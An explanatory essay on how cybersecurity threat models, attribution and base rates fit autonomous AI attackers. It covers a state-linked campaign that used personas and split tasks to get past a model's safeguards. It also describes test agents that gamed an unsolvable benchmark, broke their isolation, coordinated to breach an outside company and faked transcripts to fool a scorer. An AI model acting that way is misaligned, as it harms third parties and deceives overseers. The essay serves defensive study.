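# How cybersecurity threat models and base rates apply to autonomous AI attackers

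## The question and the terms it needs

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal, alter or destroy that data. Security teams rely on models of how attackers work, methods for identifying who carried out an attack, and records of how often attacks happen and what they cost. These tools were all developed by studying human attackers. AI systems can now carry out much of an intrusion without a person choosing each step, which raises the question of how useful these tools still are to defenders.

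In a hypothetical attack, a man who makes his living from stolen data targets a freight company with two hundred employees. He reads the company's website, emails an accounts clerk while posing as a supplier, and gets her to open an attachment that gives him control of her computer. He finds an administrator's password there and reaches the customer records through a flaw unknown to the maker of the server software. He works in the evenings from a server he has rented before, and the attack takes three weeks.

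Now suppose the same man has an AI agent and types one sentence telling it to obtain this company's customer records. The agent reads the website, writes the email, searches the clerk's computer, tries several routes to the server, drops the ones that fail and finds the flaw. It runs through the night, and the man checks on it only twice. Meanwhile, he has started copies of the agent against forty other companies.

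### The defender's vocabulary

Before either attack, the company's security staff might have written down who would want the customer records and how that person would get them. This would have been a threat model, a stated account of who might attack what, by what means, by which path and for what purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* more abstractly, as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of anything from a single piece of data to a whole computing environment.

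The false email and the search for passwords are techniques, or ways of achieving one step of an attack. The usual reference for them is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes a tactic as the "why" of an action (the intruder wants passwords) and a technique as the "how" (he copies them off a machine he controls). A procedure is the specific way an attacker carries out a technique, including the software used. People in the field shorten tactics, techniques and procedures to TTPs.

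The flaw in the server software is a zero-day, which means attackers can use it before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. NIST's *zero day attack* entry is a little narrower, covering only attacks on previously unknown flaws in hardware or software.

The next step after the theft is attribution, which means working out which machine, person, organisation or state was behind the attack. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as reducing uncertainty about "who did it?", and they argue against treating a case as either solved or unsolved. The question can also have several correct answers. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates the machine the attack came from, the perpetrator who launched it (often a human pressing keys), and the party ultimately responsible. For the freight company, these are the rented server, the man,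 and whoever may have paid him. According to Lin, which answer matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. An administrator who wants to block the traffic only needs to identify the machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify the man, and a government considering sanctions needs to know who, if anyone, he was working for.

The company's insurer, by contrast, wants a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as breaches per company per year. If 1,000 freight companies suffered 30 breaches last year (the figures are invented), the base rate is 0.03 breaches per company per year, and an insurer covering 40 such companies would expect 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 breaches a year. The 1,000 companies are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the rate comes. If the insurer had instead used all companies that hold payment data, or all those with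 fewer than 250 staff, it would have got a different rate for the same company.

### Agents and scaffolds

AI agents have no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that even the leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition focuses on the model directing its own process and tool use. Anthropic's wording is more useful for security because "on your behalf" assumes that the agent is doing a task for someone, which poorly describes an agent that breaks into something its user never mentioned.

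A language model alone takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a network connection. The scaffold, which is the code, tools and memory around the model, turns it into an agent by letting it take actions in sequence. Most scaffolds run a loop. The code gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The code runs the tool, adds the result to the record and gives the updated record to the model for the next step. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the code reaches a limit on time or money.

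The loop let the agent in the freight story drop the routes that failed. A failed login comes back as a line of text, which the model can take into account in its next step, whereas a fixed script would have repeated itself or stopped. The loop also makes the agent easy to copy. A second agent needs another running instance of the same code and model, plus the computing time to run it, without anyone having to train a second hacker. Better tools or a better memory may also be enough to make the agent more capable without changing the model.

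*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems. Once a system acts, it matters who runs it and who can see what it did. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, whether or not they intended an attack. The provider is the company that hosts the model and holds the records of its use. One company can be both. An open-weight model may have no provider, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

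### Who chose the steps, and who chose to attack

One way to sort AI attacks is by how much of the work the machine does. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) does this with a scale adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0, a person works without tools. At Level 2, AI helps with planning and humans execute. At Level 5, the system handles every task in all conditions with no human intervention. The scale is useful, but it doesn't show who wanted the attack. An agent following a criminal's order can be at the same level as one doing something its operator would strongly oppose, so it helps to separate three cases.

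- In an assisted attack, a person uses AI for single steps. The man asks a chatbot to polish his email to the clerk or to explain an error message, and he decides what to do next.
- In a directed attack, a person sets the goal and the agent runs the attack. This is the second telling of the freight story.
- In an undirected attack, the agent attacks although no one told it to. Suppose the freight company's own staff ask an agent to reconcile delivery data. The agent has no access to a supplier's database, comes across a password in an old file, and logs in with it. Nobody asked for an intrusion, and the supplier has suffered one all the same.

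An autonomous AI attacker is an AI agent that chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion itself, whether or not a person set the goal. The term covers directed and undirected attacks, but not assisted ones.

Some attacks fall between these categories. If a person approves every step the agent proposes, the attack falls between assisted and directed, and the sensible test is whether the person is really choosing the steps or approving them automatically. An instruction such as "get me the data, I don't care how" falls between directed and undirected, and the test is whether a reasonable reader would take it as a request to break in.

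*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) draws a similar legal distinction for civilians who take part in cyber operations. It grades scenarios by how much the human contributes, from carrying out the harmful act with AI assistance to only configuring an autonomous system at the start. Even in the last case, somebody set the system up for an offensive operation. The staff who wanted their delivery data reconciled did not, so the scale hardly applies to them.

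The same gap shows up in the word uplift, which means the increase in an attacker's reach, success or damage that comes from using AI. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from an AI security company, lists what AI might add for each kind of actor. Under expertise, it lists running an attack from end to end for a technical non-expert, reaching hardened targets for a criminal organisation, and wholly new kinds of threat for a state. The AI model acting by itself has its own row, which lists self-improvement and autonomous replication. That makes sense, because uplift compares an attacker with AI to the same attacker without it, and an undirected attack has no attacker once the AI is removed.

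Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, profile an AI system outside human control as a threat actor in its own right. To their knowledge, nobody had formally applied a threat-intelligence profiling framework to a non-human actor before.

### What the inherited tools assume

The tools carry assumptions about attackers that seldom needed stating while every attacker was a person. Three of them matter most here.

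Skilled human labour limits how many attacks happen. In the first telling, one intrusion took one competent man three weeks. Ten such people working all year could manage about 170 (10 × 52 ÷ 3), and 1,700 would require finding and paying ninety more. A small company may be safe largely because attacking it is not worth three weeks of a skilled person's time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes human involvement as a bottleneck that full automation would remove, possibly allowing attacks at much greater scale. It is a separate question whether the limit would disappear or shift, either to computing costs or to the work of turning stolen data into money.

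An attacker's behaviour helps to identify the attacker. Rid and Buchanan explain that this tends to work because attackers want to be efficient, so they reuse code and servers and keep to a routine. They cite the US indictment of five Chinese army officers, whose command servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai. The man in the freight story left similar traces by working in the evenings and using a familiar server. The agent that ran through the night left fewer, though the man may still have rented the same server for it. However, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, recommend against attributing an attack from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

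A forecast from a base rate is reliable only if future frequencies resemble past ones. The insurer who multiplied 40 by 0.03 assumed that next year's attackers would be about as numerous, as busy and as successful as last year's. A base rate combines those three quantities into one number. If each attacker made ten times as many attempts and better defences halved the chance that any one attempt succeeds, breaches would rise fivefold, and no one could have predicted this from last year's figure alone. Experiments on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence, can show that an agent is able to complete an intrusion, but not how many people will use such agents to attack.

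The assumptions depend on each other. Attack rates stay fairly steady partly because the supply of skilled intruders grows slowly, and intruders have recognisable habits partly because their time is limited. If labour stops being scarce, the other two assumptions will probably weaken too. They may not fail completely, because much about an attack doesn't depend on the attacker's labour. Customer records would still be worth the same amount, for example, and the freight company wouldn't patch its servers any faster.

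### What it means for a tool to apply

We can't say whether a tool still applies until we specify what job it has to do, and there are at least three possible jobs.

A tool can be used to describe attacks, predict them or guide defence. It works for description if an analyst who uses its categories can record what happened without losing anything important. It works for prediction if forecasts made with it beforehand turn out about right, either on how many attacks occur or on whom they hit. It works for guiding defence if a defender who follows it suffers less damage than one who spent the same money without it.

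One of these can succeed without the others. A base rate can predict the number of breaches among 1,000 companies fairly well without describing any of them. The freight company can close the flaw in its server without knowing who would have used it, so good guidance does not require attribution. An analyst could also describe both versions of the freight story with the same ATT&CK entries. That description would fit the agent as well as the man, but it would omit the fact that forty other companies were under attack at the same moment.

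Strom and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve AI. ATT&CK includes the use of a routine command that displays a computer's network settings, because intruders have run it to learn about the system they have entered. Technicians also run it to fix bad connections. The entry accurately describes what intruders do, but a security team that raised an alarm at every use would have more alarms than its analysts could handle. Strom and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible just to record that the command ran, in case someone needs to check later.

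## What attack-stage frameworks record about AI attacks and what they omit

Security teams commonly use two frameworks to break an intrusion into parts: ATT&CK and the older Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into stages. Both help defenders work out what an intruder still has to do and where to stop the attack, but they weren't designed to record whether a person or a machine chose the steps.

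### The Kill Chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) set out the Kill Chain, a seven-stage model of an intrusion, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They worked at Lockheed Martin, an American defence manufacturer, and wanted to stop well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. They argued that antivirus software had reduced the danger from self-spreading code, but that existing defences did too little against "focused, manually operated" intrusions. The man who attacked the freight company went through all seven stages.

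1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker chooses and researches a target. The man reads the company's website.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker packs malicious code into something he can send. The man hides his in an attachment.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target, here by email.
4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, through a software flaw or a person's mistake. The clerk opens the attachment.
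5. **Installation.** The code sets up a backdoor, which keeps the attacker's access open.
6. **Command and control.** The clerk's computer contacts the man's rented server, and he can now work inside the network.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker does what he came to do. The man finds the administrator's password, reaches the customer records and copies them.

For each stage, the defender lists the measures that could detect, block, slow or mislead the attacker. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software can detect the attack and a patch can prevent it. The attacker needs every stage to succeed, so blocking any one stops that attempt.

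Hutchins and colleagues illustrated this with three emails that one group sent to Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two, a day apart, used a then-unpatched flaw in Adobe Acrobat. The third came 19 days later with a new sender, a new subject and a zero-day in PowerPoint. But the group had kept the same backdoor and command server, so defences built from the earlier emails stopped the attack.

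Hutchins and colleagues state that the method depends on attackers having to reuse tools and servers to keep down the cost of an intrusion, and on defenders adapting faster than attackers. Both conditions are less certain when the attacker is an AI agent that can rewrite its tools for each target.

The Kill Chain also lacks detail about the part of an attack where an agent makes many of its decisions. Four of its seven stages cover getting code onto the clerk's computer and running it, while the search for the password, the move to the server and the theft all fall into the last stage.

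### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK gives much more detail about what happens after the break-in. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defenders, grounded in real-world observations. The October 2026 version of its Enterprise section, which covers company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Moving from the clerk's computer to the server falls under the tactic called lateral movement, and stealing the administrator's password falls under credential access. An intruder can use the tactics in any order, skip some and return to others.

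The catalogue also links techniques to ways of detecting them and to the groups and campaigns that have used them. Defenders at a freight company can look up a group that attacks such companies, list its known techniques and check which ones they would notice.

MITRE changes the categories when they stop being useful. In April 2026, it split the defense evasion tactic, which had covered both hiding from security software and switching it off, into two. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the two behaviours call for different responses. When an intruder hides, the defences keep running and analysts have to look for odd patterns in normal activity, whereas an intruder who disables the defences leaves them broken.

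### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest published attempt to describe AI attacks with ATT&CK is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK entries. This gave 13,873 observations, all of which had a matching entry. They covered 482 different entries and all 14 tactics of the version then in use.

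That result is weaker evidence for the catalogue than it sounds. The researchers searched the summaries for tactics, techniques and procedures, so they were unlikely to record any other kind of behaviour. They also recorded an average of about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so the data probably show whether an account used a technique, but not how often or how fast.

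Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. In the second half of the year, use shifted somewhat towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Observed account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

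Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, although the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27), which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in scores. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

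The range of techniques an attacker uses, a common shortcut for judging skill, is now a less reliable guide. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago, a range of 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-resourced and experienced group. An analyst who still draws that conclusion will overestimate many beginners.

### Why the score adds instead of multiplying

Traditional risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attacker with no flaw to use won't get in.

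Anthropic's score adds three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition to find cases that deserve attention even when one component is missing or unclear. Their example is an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Suppose this user gets 0 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for potential impact (the figures and the equal weights are invented). Adding and rescaling gives (0 + 0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 3 × 100 ≈ 57, so the case gets reviewed, whereas multiplying gives 0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0 and the case is missed.

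Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore no longer predicts anything about success. An account with 0.6 on each of the three components and one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would both score 60, even though the second may never have had a victim. The score can help a provider decide which accounts to investigate first, but an insurer couldn't use it to estimate losses.

The study also covers only those banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to map the techniques. It omits attackers whom Anthropic never caught and those who used another company's model or an open-weight one. A provider sees what people ask its model to do more clearly than what happens on the victim's network.

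The rise from 33% to 56% is a change in the mix of accounts in the sample, so it doesn't show how many attacks took place. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to it. The score, which they built themselves, gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, so it is not very surprising that accounts using Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

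### GTG-1002

The highest-scoring case in the study is a September 2025 espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE records about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Guru and colleagues describe it running on a machine set up for security testing, with open-source hacking tools that the model could operate directly. The human operators split the attacks into small tasks and invented personas to get around the model's safeguards. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. MITRE lists one step in which Claude queried a victim's internal database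 to find high-privilege accounts.

People still made some of the most important choices in the GTG-1002 attack. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that human operators selected the targets and oversaw key points of escalation, while the AI drove 80–90% of the attack lifecycle. The human role makes this a directed attack. The percentage measures the AI's share of the work, not its control over the attack, because choosing 30 targets takes little effort but determines who gets attacked.

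GTG-1002's campaign looks unremarkable in ATT&CK terms. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median of 16 techniques, but Guru and colleagues found dozens of medium-risk actors with a comparable profile and several low-risk actors that used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the AI agent, which chained the steps together and decided during the attack what to do next and which data to take.

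The explanation is plausible, but the score can't confirm it. GTG-1002 also had clear hostile intent and real victims in several governments, and both would have raised its score even if people had typed every command. The study doesn't isolate the agent's effect, which would require comparing campaigns that had similar aims and victims but differed in whether a person or an agent chose the steps.

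The case more firmly supports the narrower claim that a list of techniques leaves out how they fit together. As with the two freight attacks, the same 30 entries could describe months of work by a team or a few days of work by an agent.

### What MITRE has added since

Guru and colleagues ask for new categories that cut across the existing ones to cover behaviour such as running a whole attack through an agent or choosing targets autonomously. They mapped their data to version 18 of ATT&CK, and MITRE has released two major versions since then.

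Version 19 appeared in April 2026, before the study did. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026), an unsigned commentary, lists two new techniques that involve AI, querying public AI services and generating content such as text for phishing emails. Both describe a person using AI for single steps. The GTG-1002 campaign also has an entry, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, which maps Claude's actions to ordinary technique numbers with a comment on each. Only the comments show that an AI model carried out the steps, so software that compares just the technique numbers would miss this.

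MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce version 20, with "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The release's introduction doesn't mention orchestration, and the number of Enterprise tactics is still 15, as in the *Updates* (2026) for April. If orchestration now has an entry, it is probably one of more than 200 techniques rather than the cross-cutting category that Guru and colleagues asked for.

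Another proposal is to add the missing behaviour to ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue for AI. *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues that ATLAS is the catalogue that should evolve. But ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. For example, the scenarios that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE centre, developed using ATLAS include tricking an organisation's chatbot with hidden instructions. If the freight company owns no AI, its analysts would have to look up half of one intrusion in a catalogue they otherwise don't need.

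New entries would also be hard for the company under attack to use. Anthropic has the record of the conversation, so it can see a model decide to move to another server, but the company sees only a login.

### Do the old models suffice?

Many defenders doubt that AI attackers require new threat models. They argue that AI attackers use the same techniques as human attackers, and that defences work against a technique regardless of who or what carries it out.

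There is good support for this view. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not" in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. It recommends familiar defenses: isolating any system that runs untrusted code, giving each account as few rights as possible, and using passwords and keys that expire quickly. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI's effect on cybercrime "a change in timelines, not in type". It adds that an AI model's most damaging exploits are often chains of several flaws, and that each link gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. In the Lockheed Martin case, which also supports this view, a zero-day failed because the rest of the attack was familiar.

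CSIS also called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational", which is hard to maintain after Hugging Face. But the argument would hold even if such attacks were common, provided that both premises were true.

It is mostly true that the techniques are old, but partly because the categories are broad. ATT&CK's entry for exploiting a remote service covers any flaw in such a service, including one that nobody has seen before. A person with one zero-day and an agent with a hundred would get the same entry, even though they would pose different problems for the company they attack.

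The premise that defences act on techniques holds for barriers that are in place before the attack. If the customer database accepts no connections from the clerk's computer, the intruder's speed makes no difference. Speed does matter for detection, because an alarm helps only if someone responds in time. *What the Mexico Government Breach Means for Your Business*, from the IT services company Kinetics, cites figures from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that intruders who have broken into a network take 29 minutes on average to move deeper into it, and took 27 seconds in the fastest case. These figures are not specific to AI, but they show how little time defenders already have. If the freight company's analyst reads alerts once an hour, an intruder may move deeper into the network before the analyst sees the alert.

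Attackers that adapt during an attack pose another problem for the Kill Chain. In that model, blocking one stage defeats the attempt, and the attacker has to come back with something new. The group that attacked Lockheed Martin needed 19 days to return with its zero-day, and the analysts used the earlier emails to prepare. An AI agent may try another route within seconds, which would leave defenders little time to do the same.

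As an invented example, suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts, each by a different route with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Failed attempts also leave traces that can help the defender. If each attempt has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The alarm's usefulness depends on how fast a person or automated system reacts to it.

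Attack-stage frameworks still help a defender decide which barriers to build, and CSIS recommends dividing networks into segments so that a single flaw can't expose everything. The frameworks are less useful for deciding how much to rely on an analyst who reads alarms, because a list of stages or techniques doesn't show how quickly an attacker moves through them.

Defenders can add a measure of speed without abandoning the old models. Hutchins and colleagues already allowed for indicators that combine several signs with a quantity, such as the rate of a certain kind of traffic. The freight company could set an alarm for any account that lists users, collects passwords and logs in to a new server within two minutes. Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, also calls for detection based on behaviour. Such an alarm would catch a fast agent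 whose individual steps looked normal, though an agent told to work slowly might avoid it. It might also go off whenever the company's own software did routine maintenance at machine speed.

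## Attackers that no one directed to attack

Defenders can set alarms that trigger on an attacker's speed or methods without knowing who the attacker is. But to decide what to protect and how well, they need to know what kind of attacker to expect. Threat models usually describe attackers by intent (what they want), capability (their skill and resources), opportunity (a way in) and sensitivity to cost or punishment (what would make them give up).

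The man who attacked the freight company is easy to describe in this way. He wants customer records to sell. He has three weeks, a rented server and enough skill to use a zero-day. He gets in through a clerk who opens attachments. He'd probably give up if the job took six months, or if the police had just arrested a friend for the same thing.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divided cyber operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to what the attacker can spend on a single operation.

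| Tier | Typical operation | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attack | 1 | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Up to 10 | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber state | Up to 100 | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | Up to 1,000 | Up to $1 billion |

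The time allowed also rises, from several days at OC1 to several weeks at OC2 and several months at OC3. The man in the freight story is at OC2. People, money and time increase together on this scale, which makes sense if an attacker has to recruit skilled people and pay them for every week they work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same month, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

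In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

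Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages for each other in a software service they shared. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

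Agents also got past the controls that separated them from the internet. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private files. Another agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds more stopped their other projects to join. That afternoon, agents were running their own commands inside Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised component to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

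About 700 agents took part. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

### What the agents were trying to get

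OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about the motive. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. (Words like "wanted" and "believed" refer here to what the agents wrote in their reasoning and how they acted on it.)

Within hours of finding the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any task's flag, so they no longer needed to solve the task to get it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

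Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The investigators' explanation better fits the many agents that were already confident their tasks were impossible and so had no solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation may still be right about some agents, since all 700 probably didn't have the same motive. For instance, agents downloaded a private archive from a similar benchmark, and one coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running the practice programs themselves.

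Neither account is fully independent. OpenAI was investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

### Filling in the profile

This attacker's intent is hard to describe in a standard threat profile. OpenAI, which operated the agents, had no hostile intent. The agents' goal had little to do with Hugging Face, which they targeted because it might hold information about a test. A security team at Hugging Face could have listed every thief, spy and competitor with a reason to attack the company without including this attacker.

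The agents also differed in whether they would take part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but said they joined because it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and took no part.

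Instructions also seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its coding product, and found that the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the original rate. If this holds up, intent depends on the model, the scaffold and the instructions together, whereas a criminal gang's interest in money doesn't change with its instructions. A profile of the model alone is therefore of limited use.

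Capability is easier to observe but hard to place on the OC scale. The attack had 700 participants, which puts it between OC4 and OC5, but it lasted about four days, which fits OC1. Its cost is unknown because OpenAI withheld details of the agents' budgets.

The tiers can still describe what an AI attacker can do, if the analyst asks what size of human team could have achieved the same result. They don't describe what the attacker has to spend. The rating also depends on whether the analyst is assessing one agent or the whole group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, although the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts.

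We can describe the attacker's opportunity almost completely, but only in hindsight. We now know about the exposed credentials, the flaws in the software and the route to the internet. Before the attack, Hugging Face had no way of knowing that a test at another company had put it at risk.

### Deterrence

The threat of punishment or the expectation that an attack won't work can deter attackers. The ExploitGym agents faced one explicit threat, because their instructions said they would fail if they used anything except the specified flaw.

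The threat of failing did not stop the agents from cheating, but it gave them a reason to hide it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% faked part of the record, though every case the investigators found was a small test. In the reasoning the investigators examined, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

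It also had little effect on agents that expected to fail anyway. Agents that had seen a calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify them. Others on the board recruited them for risky experiments, arguing that the poisoned agents had nothing left to lose. Some agents wrecked their own runs to get information for the group.

There is weaker evidence that an agent can give up when an attack seems futile. The coordinator that was trying to find the practice programs at Hugging Face seemed to give up after its helpers found no sign of them. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

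Threats of prison, fines and sanctions have to be aimed at people. If someone ordered an attack, authorities can punish that person if they can identify them. In an undirected attack, the only person to punish is an operator who didn't want the attack, and punishment can at most make operators more careful. OpenAI has already stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its parameters. Losing the use of a model gives a company a reason to contain its agents, but it doesn't stop an agent that has already escaped.

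### A hacking group, an insider or an accident

When a profile has this many gaps, defenders can borrow a model from a more familiar kind of threat. At least three models could apply to the Hugging Face case, and each would lead defenders to expect different things.

**A state-grade hacking group.** Security researchers call state-linked groups that run long, complex operations advanced persistent threats, or APTs. If AI attackers resemble them, we should expect months of research on the target, a large network of servers to hide behind, and a long, quiet stay inside the victim's systems. By one rough estimate, partly based on intuition, a major APT operation takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled human work. The time an AI system would need can then be written as

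T = W ÷ (N × V × F),

where W is the human work in hours, N is the number of agents, V is their speed compared with a person, and F is the share of their activity that goes into the attack. A hundred agents working at five times human speed and hiding the attack in 1% of their activity would need 10,000 ÷ (100 × 5 × 0.01) = 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. During that time, an overseer could look for signs of the attack in the agents' stored notes or in attempts to acquire servers.

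Parts of this fit the Hugging Face case well. The agents kept shared notes on the board, divided up the work and used other people's accounts and machines as staging posts. But F was close to 1 for many of them at the height of the attack, because they weren't hiding the attack among ordinary work. If 700 agents had worked only at human speed and spent all their effort on the attack, 10,000 hours of work would have taken about 14 hours, which would have given an overseer hours rather than months to notice. (This assumes that the work divides perfectly, and it didn't.)

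The APT model is also a poor guide to stealth and choice of target. Agents in an earlier run of the same test had been so active that they caused an outage at OpenAI on July 4. A state group would normally avoid drawing that kind of attention to itself. An investigator who assumed that a state group was behind the intrusion would have looked in vain for a government that stood to gain from it.

An **insider** misuses access that an organisation has given them. This describes the agents' position at OpenAI well. OpenAI had issued them shared credentials for the software service, and in May agents had used those credentials to build an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw. Someone who expected insider attacks would have given each user a separate account with as few rights as possible and watched for unusual use, and these measures make sense for agents too.

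The insider model is less useful for Hugging Face, which hadn't given the agents a position of trust. The model also depends on human warning signs, such as debt or a grievance, and on colleagues who report suspicious behavior. An employee who suggested a burglary to 500 colleagues would probably be reported to the police, but most of the agents on the board joined in. Many were copies of the same model, so a weakness in one was likely to exist in the others.

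An investigator who treats the intrusion as an industrial accident looks for the conditions that combined to cause the harm, rather than a culprit. OpenAI takes this view when it blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

The missed warnings also look like the lead-up to an accident. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop the run. After the outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights. It fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

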